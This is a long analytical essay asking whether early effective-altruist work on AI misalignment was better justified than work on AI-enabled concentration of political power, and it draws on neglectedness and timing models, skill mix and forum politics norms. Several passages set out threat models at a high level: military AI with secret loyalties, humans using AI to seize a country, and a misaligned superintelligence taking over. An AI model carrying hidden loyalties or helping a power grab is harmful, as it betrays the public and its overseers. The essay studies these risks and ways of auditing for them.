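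A defender of the self-interest argument can answer that a hidden seizure of power requires one group to have a large lead in AI. If several companies have systems of similar quality, each has the means and the motive to expose the others, and the public can get a second opinion. 80,000 Hours accepts that such a lead might not appear, because automating AI research might speed up progress less than people fear. It also suggests that plotters might hesitate to depend on AI systems that could turn on them.

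Self-interest is therefore a good reason to expect opposition to a slow, visible grab for power, but a weak reason to expect opposition to a fast or hidden one. Specialists can still do useful work here, such as auditing AI systems for secret loyalties or pressing for laws that protect whistleblowers. If that work lets legislators, judges and rival companies see the danger in time, a few specialists could prompt much wider resistance. One more specialist would then be more valuable than the size of that wider resistance suggests.

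### The cuts since 2025

Much of the money for democracy assistance is now gone. President Trump paused American development aid in January 2025, and by July the US Agency for International Development, which had handled about 70% of the democracy budget, had stopped running aid programmes. Carothers and colleagues estimate that his administration eliminated more than 80% of American democracy aid.

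The Global Democracy Coalition's *When Aid Fades* (2025) counts more than 1,600 terminated grants worth over $14 billion. The total includes peacebuilding, and it cannot be compared with annual spending because it adds up the full value of each award. It is also uncertain, since the US government never published a full list and kept revising its decisions. Nearly half of the organisations that answered the coalition's surveys had relied on the United States for at least half of their budgets.

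Other donors have not filled the gap. Youngs and Carothers report that France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden have also cut their democracy aid. Total official aid fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, the largest annual fall on record, according to the OECD's *Preliminary Official Development Assistance Levels in 2025* (2026). Political scientists have lost less funding, although Goodman thinks APSA is unlikely to receive a new federal research award for 2026 to 2029.

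The cuts matter to someone choosing now, though they aren't evidence that anyone chose wrongly in 2016, when the money was still there. Cutting $2.56 billion a year by 80% leaves about $500 million. Hilton put spending on AI risk at around $50 million in 2020. If that spending has not fallen since, American democracy aid is now at most about ten times as large, compared with about 200 times in 2017. Democracy aid is still more crowded by this measure, but by a much smaller margin, and growth in AI safety spending accounts for much of the change. Under logarithmic returns, and ignoring other donors, an extra dollar of democracy aid would do about five times as much good as it did before the cuts.

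The cuts also cast doubt on the durability of some of these institutions. The United States spent more than fifty years building up its support for democracy abroad, and one administration dismantled most of it in a few months. Other parts survived because power in Washington is divided. *Conservative push to defund US democracy org falls flat — for now* (Igoe, 2026) reports that in early 2026 both chambers of Congress defeated attempts to defund the National Endowment for Democracy, a mostly government-funded grant-maker. The endowment also went to court over money it accused the administration of withholding. *Congress's political action arm drops call for injunction against Trump admin*, a newsletter article by Poulson that is hostile to the endowment, reports that the endowment withdrew its request for an injunction after receiving part of a $315 million allocation. Legislatures and courts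 rest on constitutions, so a president cannot close them by cancelling grants.

Some of the lost effort may be replaced by work in the United States, where the leading AI companies are based. Carothers and colleagues found that some private American donors were spending more on democracy, mostly to protect it at home.

### Whether general work carries over

All these figures concern political power in general, so the argument works only if general work on power also protects people against AI-enabled power concentration.

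Some existing protections would clearly still work against people who use AI to concentrate power. A legislature that controls the military budget can refuse to pay for AI systems that obey one official personally. A law that protects whistleblowers can cover an engineer who finds a secret loyalty in a model. Other protections work because rulers need people. A strike hurts a government that depends on what workers produce and the taxes they pay, and a court order takes effect because officials carry it out. If AI systems did all this work, a strike would do the government little harm, and whether a court order took effect would depend on how the systems had been trained. 80,000 Hours argues more generally that today's checks and balances were designed for "a world which runs on human labour".

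In 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people working to reduce the risk of AI-enabled power concentration, and of one public grant round, worth $4 million. If even a small share of the work done by courts, universities and civil society also reduces that risk, it could amount to more effort than the specialists supply. The argument can therefore hold even if most general work on power is irrelevant to AI. It fails if the relevant share is close to zero, because AI-enabled power concentration would then have been about as neglected as misalignment. The size of APSA or of the aid budget is not evidence of how large that share is.

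## The case from a technical community's skills

Another defence of the early focus on misalignment rests on the skills of the people available, and it works even if the relevant share was zero. Many members of the effective altruist and rationalist communities were programmers, mathematicians or philosophers, and few had studied law or government. They could start on alignment research with the skills they had. If they were much better at it than at politics, they were right to choose it even if the concentration of power was equally important and equally neglected.

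### Comparative advantage

Suppose there are ten programmers and ten political scientists. The invented numbers below show how much good one person from each group does in a year of work on each problem. A unit of good is worth the same on both problems.

| | Alignment | Political power |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 8 | 4 |
| Political scientist | 1 | 3 |

The programmers are better at both alignment work and work on power. If they work on alignment and the political scientists work on power, the total is 80 + 30 = 110 units. If the groups swap, it is 10 + 40 = 50. If everyone works on alignment it is 90, and if everyone works on power it is 70. So the programmers should work on alignment. Economists would say they have a comparative advantage in it, because a programmer gives up half a unit of work on power (4/8) for each unit of alignment work, while a political scientist gives up three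 (3/1).

In this example, though, each person can choose the problem on which they do more good without thinking about the other group. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* explains that comparative advantage changes this choice mainly when returns diminish or when roles depend on each other.

Suppose a programmer does 9 units of good on power instead of 4. A programmer deciding alone would now choose power. But suppose also that each problem has room for only one team of ten, and a second team would add nothing. With the programmers on alignment and the political scientists on power, the total is still 80 + 30 = 110. If they swapped, it would be 90 + 10 = 100. The programmers should therefore take alignment, even though they do less good there than on power. If there were room for everyone, both groups should work on power, for a total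 of 120.

This result also requires the political scientists to respond to what the programmers do. If the political scientists will keep studying ordinary elections regardless, the programmers are choosing between 80 units on alignment and 90 on AI-enabled power concentration, and they should work on power concentration. 80,000 Hours points out that prices coordinate people in a market, but people trying to do good need other ways to find out what others are doing.

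With the original numbers, the programmers should choose alignment whether or not anyone else works on power, because 80 is more than 40. So the argument is strongest if programmers are much worse at working on power than on alignment, but nobody has measured the difference.

People can also misjudge their strengths by comparing themselves with the wrong group. *Comparative advantage in the talent market*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it a common error to switch between comparing oneself with one's friends and with the whole community. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* says that the theory of comparative advantage misleads people more often than it helps them.

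The choice of group matters a lot for political scientists. 80,000 Hours had the impression, without a survey to confirm it, that software engineering, mathematics and philosophy skills were relatively common in effective altruism and that arts and humanities skills were relatively rare. If that was right, the same reasoning that favors a programmer working on alignment would favor a political scientist in that community working on the concentration of political power rather than retraining as a programmer.

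### Dewey's 2017 talk

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, came close to this argument in his 2017 talk, though he didn't mention comparative advantage. He discussed which research fields a funder knew how to build, and his answer depended on where people with the right skills were.

He divided the dangers of transformative AI into strategic risks and misalignment risks. Strategic risks come from how governments, companies and other influential actors respond to the technology and use it. His examples were arms races, pre-emptive conflict, and a government or company gaining a strong lead in AI and using it against most people's interests, which could shift the distribution of resources and rights. AI-enabled power concentration is therefore one of the strategic risks. He discussed strategic risks first because he thought they had "historically been less emphasized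 in the EA community".

Open Philanthropy wanted to build professional fields for both kinds of risk. Dewey thought good outcomes were much more likely if people had spent years working on these problems and criticising each other's work before transformative AI arrived. A funder could also measure a field's growth, whereas nobody can run repeated experiments on the long-term future.

For strategic risks, he wanted people who could work out what influential actors should do in different scenarios. They would need to know about geopolitics, global governance and the history of technology policy, and have a working knowledge of machine learning to understand developers' forecasts. He said Open Philanthropy was "not really sure how to build this field", because it didn't know where to find such people and no academic discipline already had them. It was funding FHI, talking to governments, think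 tanks and companies, and making a few experimental grants to see who would be productive.

Dewey had a much clearer plan for misalignment, because he believed that academic machine learning already contained people with the right skills. Open Philanthropy could pay professors to take on students and fund workshops where they met. It had made large grants to groups led by Stuart Russell at Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, and was planning a fellowship for doctoral students. Dewey argued that this was among the best approaches even if time was short, since doctoral students already had many of the necessary skills. He had also found it easier than expected to interest AI researchers in the problems.

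Dewey still thought strategic risks deserved attention. One questioner suggested they might be the biggest danger, given how much the winner of an AI race could gain. Dewey replied that nobody should invent a strategy in a panic at the last minute, and that the work needed full-time experts. Because Open Philanthropy didn't yet know what to do, he wanted it to develop people who could find out.

Dewey's reason for finding alignment easier to fund partly contradicts the claim that others already work on power, because he had looked for a discipline with the right people and hadn't found one. In the three-factor test, a shortage of suitable people lowers tractability, because money achieves less when there is nobody to hire, but it also makes the problem more neglected. Dewey said that neglectedness "still looks really high" for the whole area, including strategic risks.

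Both claims can be true if many scholars understood political power but very few of them also understood AI. A defender then has to count those scholars as possible recruits rather than as people already preventing AI-enabled power concentration. Dewey may also have missed some people, since he was a funder with a technical portfolio and was outside political science.

### Bringing in other skills

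A community can recruit people with skills it lacks. Dewey himself planned to recruit for alignment, since many of the professors and students he hoped to fund were not yet working on the problem. A community's skills therefore depend partly on its earlier priorities. The technical emphasis of 80,000 Hours' 2016 advice probably attracted more programmers and mathematicians, so it is partly circular to defend the focus on misalignment by pointing out how technical the community is.

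The field has since become less technical. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 300 full-time staff did technical work in 2022 and 100 did non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. By 2025 there were about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff, so the technical share had fallen from 75% to about 55%.

These figures are rough, and they leave out many academics because they count staff at organisations that work on AI safety. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge said that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on governing the most advanced AI. Part of the apparent growth may also come from a wider count. Organisations founded in 2022 or earlier account for about 290 of the 489 non-technical staff in the 2025 data, so the 2022 figure may have missed some of them. Even if the true non-technical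 figure for 2025 were only 250, though, the ratio would be 2.4 to 1, lower than in 2022.

People counted as "non-technical" may also lack training in law or politics, since the group includes campaigners and forecasters. Fellowship programmes publish more about people's backgrounds. LawAI's *Seasonal Fellowships* says the Institute for Law & AI offers places to law students, practising lawyers and academics. Applicants for the tracks on American and European law generally need formal legal training, but not previous AI work. The institute ran winter and summer cohorts in 2026. Its American summer fellows receive $2,000 a week, plus $10,000 if they move to Washington. At those rates, ten weeks would cost $30,000 for a fellow who moves, before staff time, so a funder can try out a young lawyer fairly cheaply.

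MATS, a large research fellowship in AI safety, has also taken people from outside computer science. Its *Policy and Governance* page lists law, political science, public administration and history among the backgrounds of strong past candidates. Most of its places are still technical. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), an unsigned analysis of its summer 2026 applications, reports that 126 of 2,203 applicants received offers. Of those 126, 107 had applied to the empirical track, for experimental machine learning research, and 17 to policy and strategy. Applicants could choose several tracks, so some people are in both groups.

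The imbalance is similar across the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations have published about hiring, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. Its author found 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships, and guesses that the number of people they train each year is in the mid-hundreds. Such totals count some people more than once. *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, a study of over 600 alumni of nine programmes, found that more than 10% went on to another fellowship.

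Some recruits now have the combination of skills that Dewey couldn't find. *2026 AI Policy Fellows* (2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, introduces one fellow who is a former Foreign Office official and had earlier built neural networks at a NASA research centre. But one person with this background doesn't show that a discipline has formed, and the hiring review still found signs that organisations wanted more people who understood both AI and policy.

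Recruitment is also harder than you might expect from the growth in numbers. Government jobs may require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree, and many are in Washington or Brussels. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on the experience of 13 professionals from fields including law and policy, who had worked for an average of 15 years and described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made. Thirteen people are too few to represent everyone who tries, but if experienced lawyers find the move this hard, a funder can't quickly turn a technical community into one with a mix of skills.

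A shortage of lawyers and political scientists can't fully explain the recent choice of topics either. AI-enabled power concentration had only a few dozen known specialists in 2025, and most non-technical staff were working on something else.

### Technical work against power grabs

The argument also depends on programmers having little to offer against the concentration of power, but some of the work needs their skills. For example, auditors could check an army's AI system for a secret loyalty by giving it the same task on behalf of many different officials and seeing whether it favours one of them. They could also search its training data for examples that teach it to do so. Programmers would do much of this auditing, to the extent that it is effective.

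Computer hardware offers another route. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* (2026), which introduces the members of an AI research fellowship, includes an electrical and computer engineering undergraduate who studies ways to enforce rules on AI through the chips it runs on. He lists the concentration of power among his interests.

In the worked example, these projects raise the programmer's score on power above 4. If it rises to 7, programmers still do slightly more good on alignment, but a modest difference in scale or neglectedness could reverse the choice. Some projects don't fit the table because they help with both problems. For example, a method for finding hidden goals in an AI system could reveal both a secret loyalty and a misaligned goal. Technical work still isn't enough on its own, because someone has to persuade the army to allow an audit and to act on what it finds.

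### One person's career and a movement's plans

An experienced machine learning engineer choosing a job this year has a good reason to work on alignment, because it uses skills they already have. Learning constitutional law would take years, and they would then compete with people who had practised it for decades. This reason applies even if work on the concentration of political power is just as important and no more crowded. But a good job in that field auditing models for hidden loyalties could still be better, because it would use the same skills.

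Students have less reason to choose a problem based on their current skills because, as the post on the talent market points out, a major career change makes more sense early on than after years in one field. A 19-year-old who enjoys both mathematics and politics can still become a political scientist who understands machine learning, a combination that was scarce in 2017 and may still be.

80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* recommends that a community think about the best allocation of people across roles and move towards it. Another 80,000 Hours article advises people to consider the community's future membership, which will probably resemble the general population more closely as it grows. A movement that plans this way can look for the skills it lacks and recruit people who have them.

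A large funder can affect the answer directly because it helps decide which skills the field will have in ten years, so it can't treat the present mix as fixed. The hiring review puts Coefficient Giving's share of philanthropic money for AI safety at probably well over half. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found that 120 safety papers credited Coefficient Giving under its old name, compared with 10 for the next philanthropic funder.

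The same analysis gives funders some reason to reconsider technical work. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers came from organisations or funders in the dedicated safety field, but in 2026 only 150 of 954 did. Outsiders now write most safety papers, although many of those papers may have little to do with the dangers that worried Dewey. If some of them do address misalignment, people with the right skills will now work on it outside the dedicated field too.

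Funders also have fixed skills. Dewey spent a lot of time with professors and students to judge which projects fitted Open Philanthropy's unusual interests. Grant-makers who know machine learning can judge a proposal on reward learning more easily than one on emergency powers, so they might reasonably begin with alignment while they hire colleagues who understand law and politics. The hiring review reports only 30 to 60 grant-makers in AI safety worldwide, so such colleagues may be hard to find.

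A funder who expected transformative AI within a few years would also have to rely mostly on people who already had the skills. Dewey wanted projects that would be useful if human-level AI arrived within about 20 years, which left time to train new people. A student who entered university in 2017, the year of his talk, could have finished a bachelor's degree and an American law degree by 2024.

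## The case from expected future attention

A problem that few people work on today may be crowded by the time it matters. This possibility also supports the early focus on misalignment, even if nobody was working on AI-enabled power concentration in 2016. Voters, legislators and journalists can recognise a company or a president gaining too much power, and most of them would object. They may take up the political risks from AI once these become visible, while misalignment stays too technical and obscure to attract them. If so, someone who starts early should work on misalignment.

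The argument combines a rule about timing with a forecast about politics. Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out the rule in 2014 and 2015, but neither compared misalignment with the concentration of power. The closest published statement of the forecast comes from 80,000 Hours, which expects the electorate, civil society and the media to try very hard to keep their power "if they are able to tell what's going on". 80,000 Hours offers this as a reason power might stay distributed, and doesn't conclude that people working early should leave the problem alone.

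### Total effort before the deadline

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared the value of a little extra work on two existential risks, A and B. If v is the value of that work, then

v(A)/v(B) = p(A)/p(B) × c(A)/c(B) × n(A)/n(B) × r(B)/r(A)

Here p is the probability that people will have to face the risk, and n is how relevant work done now will turn out to be. The term c reflects how uncertain we are about a problem's difficulty. Cotton-Barratt expects it to matter little, since even if that uncertainty spanned six orders of magnitude for one problem and three for the other, the result would change by a factor of only two. The term r is all the relevant work that people will have done by the time they need a solution.

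Suppose that before the decisive moment, people will put 10,000 worker-years into preventing AI-enabled power concentration and 100 into preventing misalignment, and that the other three ratios equal 1. Under logarithmic returns, an extra worker-year on misalignment is worth 10,000/100 = 100 times as much as one on power concentration, even if both fields have equally few workers today.

The hundredfold advantage shrinks quickly if the forecast is uncertain. Cotton-Barratt points out that we should average 1/r over the possible futures, which is not the same as averaging r and then dividing. Suppose there is a 90% chance that power concentration gets its 10,000 worker-years and a 10% chance that the crowd never forms and it gets only 100. The average of 1/r is then

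0.9/10,000 + 0.1/100 = 0.00109,

compared with 0.01 for misalignment. The advantage of misalignment falls from 100 times to about 9. At even odds, it falls to about 2. An extra person is so valuable in the future where nobody else turns up that a small chance of that future dominates the average. Someone who uses this argument to justify a large preference for misalignment therefore has to be very confident about the politics.

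Cotton-Barratt's own example shows how hard such forecasts are. He used estimates from researchers at FHI to compare safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years with safety work for AI that arrives 20 to 70 years away. The median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as later arrival, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the later problem would receive 10 times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so work on the early scenario came out about three times as valuable, although that scenario was less likely. But the five estimates of the last ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30, a factor of about 20, even though the researchers knew the field well. With a ratio of 1.4, work on the early scenario would have been only about half as valuable as work on the later one.

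### How early workers affect later ones

The calculation so far assumes that work today has no effect on how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt also considered the opposite, that work on each problem grows exponentially and that past work drives the growth. Under that assumption, if someone adds 1% to the work already done, the total stays 1% higher at every later date. The comparison between problems then uses the amount of past work instead of the amount of expected future work.

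Suppose people have so far put 10 worker-years into power concentration and 50 into misalignment. One more worker-year is a 10% increase for power concentration and a 2% increase for misalignment, so it does five times as much good on power concentration. The early worker helps to enlarge the 10,000 worker-years still to come, so they no longer count against joining. Cotton-Barratt's comparison reversed in the same way: work on the later scenario came out about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early one.

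He thought that the truth lay somewhere between the two models. Here it may lie closer to the first, because the forecast is that voters and governments will respond to events whether or not anyone has prepared the subject for them. People who work on the problem early can't take credit for attention that would have come anyway, but they may still influence what voters and governments do.

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord explained why this influence could matter more than direct work. We are "nearsighted" about distant problems, so research done long in advance may address the wrong risk, or the right one in the wrong way. Changing a movement's direction and increasing the amount of labour available later both avoid this difficulty, and both are worth more the sooner they happen. Ord thought an hour spent recruiting people early could well produce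 a hundred hours of later work.

He guessed that specific research might have less than a tenth as much value now as it would later, while work on growth or direction might have ten times as much value now. He had no measurements behind these rough figures, but if they are even approximately right, the kind of work someone does could matter as much as the hundredfold difference between the two problems in the example. Someone who wrote the first good account of how an AI-enabled coup might happen, giving later legislators something to act on, might have done more good than someone doing narrow technical research on misalignment.

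Ord's essay therefore supports the early emphasis on technical alignment research only awkwardly. He advised spending the next decade setting direction, building capacity and recruiting, and leaving most research on specific risks until later. One of his examples is someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer and then learns that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy mattered more. He allowed that some early research might be worthwhile because it would make the subject academically respectable and attract many more researchers. Dewey later hoped to achieve much the same with grants to professors.

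He was also writing when a survey of 174 experts had estimated a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and he thought most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. Cotton-Barratt was more worried about AI coming soon, because only people already working on the problem could help in that case. His reasoning favours starting direct research early, but it applies to both misalignment and the concentration of power.

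### Protections that have to come first

A newer version of the timing argument counts AI systems among the future workers. *Neglectedness should account for AI labour*, a short forum post, points out that infinite ethics (the ethics of infinitely large populations) is neglected today but might not be if AI systems can work on it later. This could be a powerful argument for working on alignment. A misaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would take over, and the other problems would no longer matter. If it were aligned, people could ask it to solve those problems, including the concentration of political power. On this reasoning, alignment is the only problem that needs work in advance.

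Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, sets out this argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* and rejects it. It thinks people could use AI systems of intermediate ability to seize a country or an AI company, and would then control the superintelligence that everyone else had hoped to consult. It expects this danger to come earlier than any AI takeover, since it is surely easier for AI systems to take power when they are helping willing humans who already have some.

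An earlier deadline makes a big difference to r. Suppose 50 people work on power concentration this year and their number doubles annually. They will have done 350 worker-years in total after three years and 6,350 after seven. If someone takes power after three years instead of seven, most of that work comes too late, and an extra worker-year is about 18 times as valuable.

Some protections are also easier to obtain while nobody knows who will win. In Forethought's example, the United States and China agree to share power and benefits whichever of them develops superintelligence first. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer has a reason to share. Similarly, nearly all Americans might now support rules to stop one person or a tiny group from taking complete control of the government,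 but those who later come to expect such power will oppose the rules.

Other delays come from ordinary politics. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and officials who hold power when superintelligence arrives may have years left in their terms. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and those norms could affect how many armed drones each country builds later. In Cotton-Barratt's formula, these factors raise n for work on power concentration. Nearsightedness usually makes early work less relevant than later work, but later work on a constitutional safeguard may come when its opponents can block it.

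A defender of the focus on misalignment has two replies. First, early protections against concentrated power might not last, since, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, someone in authority could remove them when they become inconvenient. This is a good objection to a rule that a president can cancel alone, but a weaker one to protections that several independent institutions would have to give up. Second, alignment has deadlines too. Forethought includes the risk of an AI takeover among the problems that arise before superintelligence can help. Both risks therefore need early work and can't safely be left for people or AI systems to address later.

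### Who else will turn up

The forecast also assumes that far more people will work on one risk than on the other. There is a good general reason to expect a response to power grabs. *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, a LessWrong post, argues that forecasters often underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster. One of its examples is the year 2000 problem, the fear that computers would fail because they stored years as two digits.

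The Y2K example doesn't show that political risks attract more attention than technical ones. Most people never saw the faulty code, but companies and governments still paid programmers to fix it. Those programmers had a known fault and an exact date, and alignment researchers have neither. Still, the case shows that a technical problem can attract a lot of skilled work without many voters understanding it.

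*Neglectedness is not enough*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason to expect the same for AI. It distinguishes neglect caused by a lack of empathy for the victims from neglect caused by bad reasoning. The second kind is less stable, because people have an interest in correcting their mistakes. The post observes that society has put more resources into climate change and AI as the threats have become more real and noticeable. Misalignment threatens nearly everyone, so if people overlooked it in 2015 because they hadn't understood it, we should expect more of them to work on it as they come to understand it.

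Companies will do some of this work for their own reasons. In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, an interview with an AI researcher, the host thinks it crucial to ask which safety problems industry and commercial incentives will solve unaided. The forecast differs for the two risks because developers have a commercial reason to fix misbehaviour that customers notice, but no similar reason to limit their own power. The same difference applies to AI labour, since developers decide what their best systems work on. *Neglectedness should account for AI labour* warns that they may not assign those systems to problems that conflict with their incentives.

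These considerations suggest that each risk will get some help that the other won't. Voters are more likely to act against a company that has grown too powerful, and engineers are more likely to correct a model that misbehaves. Hidden alignment failures and hidden or very fast seizures of power would remain neglected, so a person choosing work by expected future attention would find problems to work on in both areas.

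Attention can also do harm. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, another forum post, says that people's suspicion of power-seeking companies is mostly "priced in", which supports the forecast of a public reaction. But it also predicts that more attention to AI will lead to fiercer struggles over who controls it. 80,000 Hours worries that publicising the risk could give ideas to the people it hopes to restrain, or start a scramble to take power before someone else does. Such people would add to the attention paid to power and AI but not to r, which includes only work that reduces the risk.

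### Attention in 2025 and 2026

If the forecast was right, we would expect skilled work on AI-enabled power concentration to have grown towards the size of the alignment field as AI became prominent. We would also expect legislatures to have begun adopting specific protections, such as rules against military AI that obeys one official personally, and alignment to have remained a small specialist subject that politicians ignored. The forecast would be wrong if misalignment attracted at least as many skilled people and as much political interest as power concentration did.

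The prediction had not come true by 2017, when Dewey still thought the whole area highly neglected. By 2025, far more people worked on alignment than on power concentration. Technical AI safety organisations had gained about 300 staff in three years, several times the few dozen known specialists in AI-enabled power concentration. 80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people work on alignment and control in total.

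One weakness of the comparison is that nobody has published a count of specialists in AI-enabled power concentration for 2022. If there were only two or three, their number grew by a larger percentage than the number of alignment researchers, and the forecast could still turn out right if that growth continued. But someone who chose misalignment in 2016 because they expected it to stay more neglected would have been wrong for at least nine years.

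Political attention is harder to measure. In July 2026, Bloomberg reported on a letter from AI company employees in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt to pace tech growth*. Slower development would give alignment researchers more time to find solutions and legislatures more time to pass laws, so a government could have reason to agree whether it wanted to reduce the risk of misalignment or of concentrated power. The request doesn't fit a forecast that politicians will take up one risk and leave the other to specialists.

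The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't fit the forecast any better. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Outside audits could help with both risks, but the accord is voluntary, and President Trump said he would choose someone to oversee it. Company executives and a president are among the people best placed to use AI to take power, so an agreement between them is weak protection against that danger. A law giving Congress or the courts the right to inspect military AI would have been much better evidence for the forecast.

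Misalignment had also become easier for the public to see, as when Grok praised Hitler in July 2025. A hidden goal in a more capable system would be much harder to notice, so part of the problem may still be as obscure as the forecast assumed. Two political events and one chatbot failure are too little evidence to show how attention divided over two years. Counting the bills, hearings and news stories about each risk would be a better test.

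Those counts would still need to be converted into useful work. If each of the 1,100 employees had spent a full working day on the letter, they would have contributed about five worker-years, and signing takes much less than a day. However, public attention may be more useful against power concentration than against misalignment, because legislators can act against a power grab directly by voting, whereas for misalignment they mostly have to fund research. This is the best remaining argument for the forecast, since a large political response could then make up for a small number of specialists.

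A defender can add that the expected attention hasn't arrived because nobody has yet used AI to seize a country. If so, the forecast can't be fully tested until it is too late to act on the result. Some of the people who could respond will lose their influence before then. Forethought suggests that machine learning researchers could refuse as a group to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines, and warns that they will lose most of this power once AI systems can do their research for them.

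## The case for staying out of partisan politics

Some people avoid work on political power because it can draw them into party politics, however few others are doing it. Anyone who worries about a power grab eventually has to discuss who might attempt one, and in a democracy the likely people usually belong to a party. Many effective altruists and rationalists try to keep party politics out of their discussions because they think it damages reasoning and makes enemies. They can discuss misalignment without bringing in parties, because the threat is an AI system that nobody can correct.

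Staying out of politics could mean giving up any of three activities: supporting candidates, studying how people gain and keep power, and building safeguards that bind whoever wins, such as a law that lets courts inspect military AI. The usual reasons for staying out are good reasons not to support candidates, but much weaker reasons not to study power or build safeguards.

### Yudkowsky's essay and Hanson's tug-of-war

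Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gave the norm its slogan in February 2007 with the essay *Politics is the Mind-Killer*. He argued that people evolved in groups where losing a political argument could get them killed, and that they still argue as if it could. In his view, once people know which side they are on, they support every argument for that side and attack every argument for the other, even if they weigh evidence calmly in their professional lives.

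Yudkowsky's example comes from AI research. In a standard problem, all Quakers are pacifists and no Republicans are, and the task is to decide whether Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican, is a pacifist. Researchers use it to study how a system should reason when two general rules conflict. Yudkowsky thought it distracted readers and could make Republicans feel unwelcome in the field. He advised people making a point about science or rationality to avoid examples from current politics. If the point was about politics itself, he suggested discussing Louis XVI and the French Revolution.

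Yudkowsky's advice is about which examples to use and where to practise reasoning. He called politics an important subject and denied wanting people to be apolitical. A researcher would follow his advice closely by studying how Chile's officers carried out the 1973 coup and asking which of their soldiers' tasks AI could do now. Yudkowsky gave no evidence for his evolutionary explanation of partisanship, but one can reject it and still accept that partisans often judge an argument by whose side it helps.

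In *Policy Tug-O-War*, published in May 2007, the economist Robin Hanson describes all possible policies as points in a space with thousands or millions of dimensions. Public debate runs along only a few of them, such as higher or lower taxes. Hanson cites the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who could explain 85% of the variation in votes in the US Congress with a single dimension. He compares each debated dimension to a rope with a crowd pulling at either end. One more person hardly moves the rope, and has little reason to think they know better than everyone else which way it should go. Hanson recommends pulling the rope sideways, which means changing policy along a dimension the public isn't debating. On taxes, one could leave the overall rate alone and ask whether this year's tax should depend on last year's income.

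Hanson's point is partly a neglectedness argument. Few people have considered the sideways moves, so a newcomer has a better chance of finding a good one. He also argues that few people will bother to resist these moves, which is a claim about tractability. But his picture of a tug-of-war differs from ordinary diminishing returns, where earlier workers have already taken the best opportunities. People who pull in opposite directions mostly cancel each other out, so a political subject can receive an enormous amount of work and still leave plenty to do.

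Working on misalignment was a sideways pull in 2007, because no party had a position on it. A rule against secret loyalties in military AI is also a sideways pull. Hanson's argument favours both over joining a campaign, but gives no reason to choose between them. He also admitted that sideways proposals find it harder to win attention and support. That is a bigger problem for a safeguard, which needs a majority in a legislature, than for technical research, which can start without one.

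### The rules on the forums

In 2020, LessWrong's *Mod Notice about Election Discussion* acknowledged that the norm based on the essay was "a bit more expansive than the original post suggests". The moderators gave three reasons for making posts about the presidential election harder to find: political examples make it harder to agree on general ideas, political threads attract people who care less about reasoning well, and those threads drive away people who dislike politics or fear for their reputation. Members could still write about politics on their personal blogs on the site. One member, who regretted not having learned more about politics earlier, replied that people interested in rationality couldn't avoid it forever.

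The EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists, has a similar rule. Its moderators allow political posts but keep two kinds off the homepage: posts for or against particular candidates, and posts on policies with only a tenuous connection to the movement's main causes. General methods for evaluating candidates can stay on the homepage, as can policy questions that bear directly on a core cause, so a post on how AI could let a ruler do without soldiers should qualify. The moderators reserved the right to make exceptions, for example if the candidate of a "Destroy Human Civilization" party were leading the polls in a country with nuclear weapons.

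A dispute on the day of the 2024 American election shows how the rule works in practice. In *Politics and the EA Forum*, Rendall (2024) complained that the site had taken his post off the homepage after it scored 23 points in about an hour. The post had argued for one presidential candidate on five criteria, including AI governance and the prevention of nuclear war. One reader thought this was a double standard, because the moderators had left long, bitter threads about the movement's own scandals on the homepage. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, answered that those threads should have been less visible too. He added that a subject can be difficult but not impossible to discuss rationally.

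When another reader asked for examples of political discussions that had harmed the forum, the replies offered little evidence. People mentioned posts attacking someone for associating with right-wing figures, and a quarrel over the speakers at a conference. One participant remembered the political discussions as quite civil, but thought the policy might be the reason. Testing that would require relaxing the policy for a while, as some members proposed.

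Readers can also enforce the norm more strictly than moderators do. One commenter on *The real threat to American democracy* said they had strongly downvoted it because they wanted such content to stay far away from the forum. That reader might not have downvoted a post that was neutral between the parties. But someone who wanted to write about power could easily conclude from such votes that the whole subject was unwelcome.

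### Charity law, access and money

*Politics is an EA blindspot* (2025), by the forum user LintzA, lists the practical reasons for staying out of partisan politics. People who take sides can antagonise opponents, lose influence and funding, and tie a cause that both parties might support to just one of them.

Charity law is the most clear-cut of these reasons, but its restriction is narrow. American charities with the usual tax-exempt status, known as 501(c)(3), may not take part in election campaigns. They may still discuss policy and argue for it, so they can study the concentration of power and propose safeguards.

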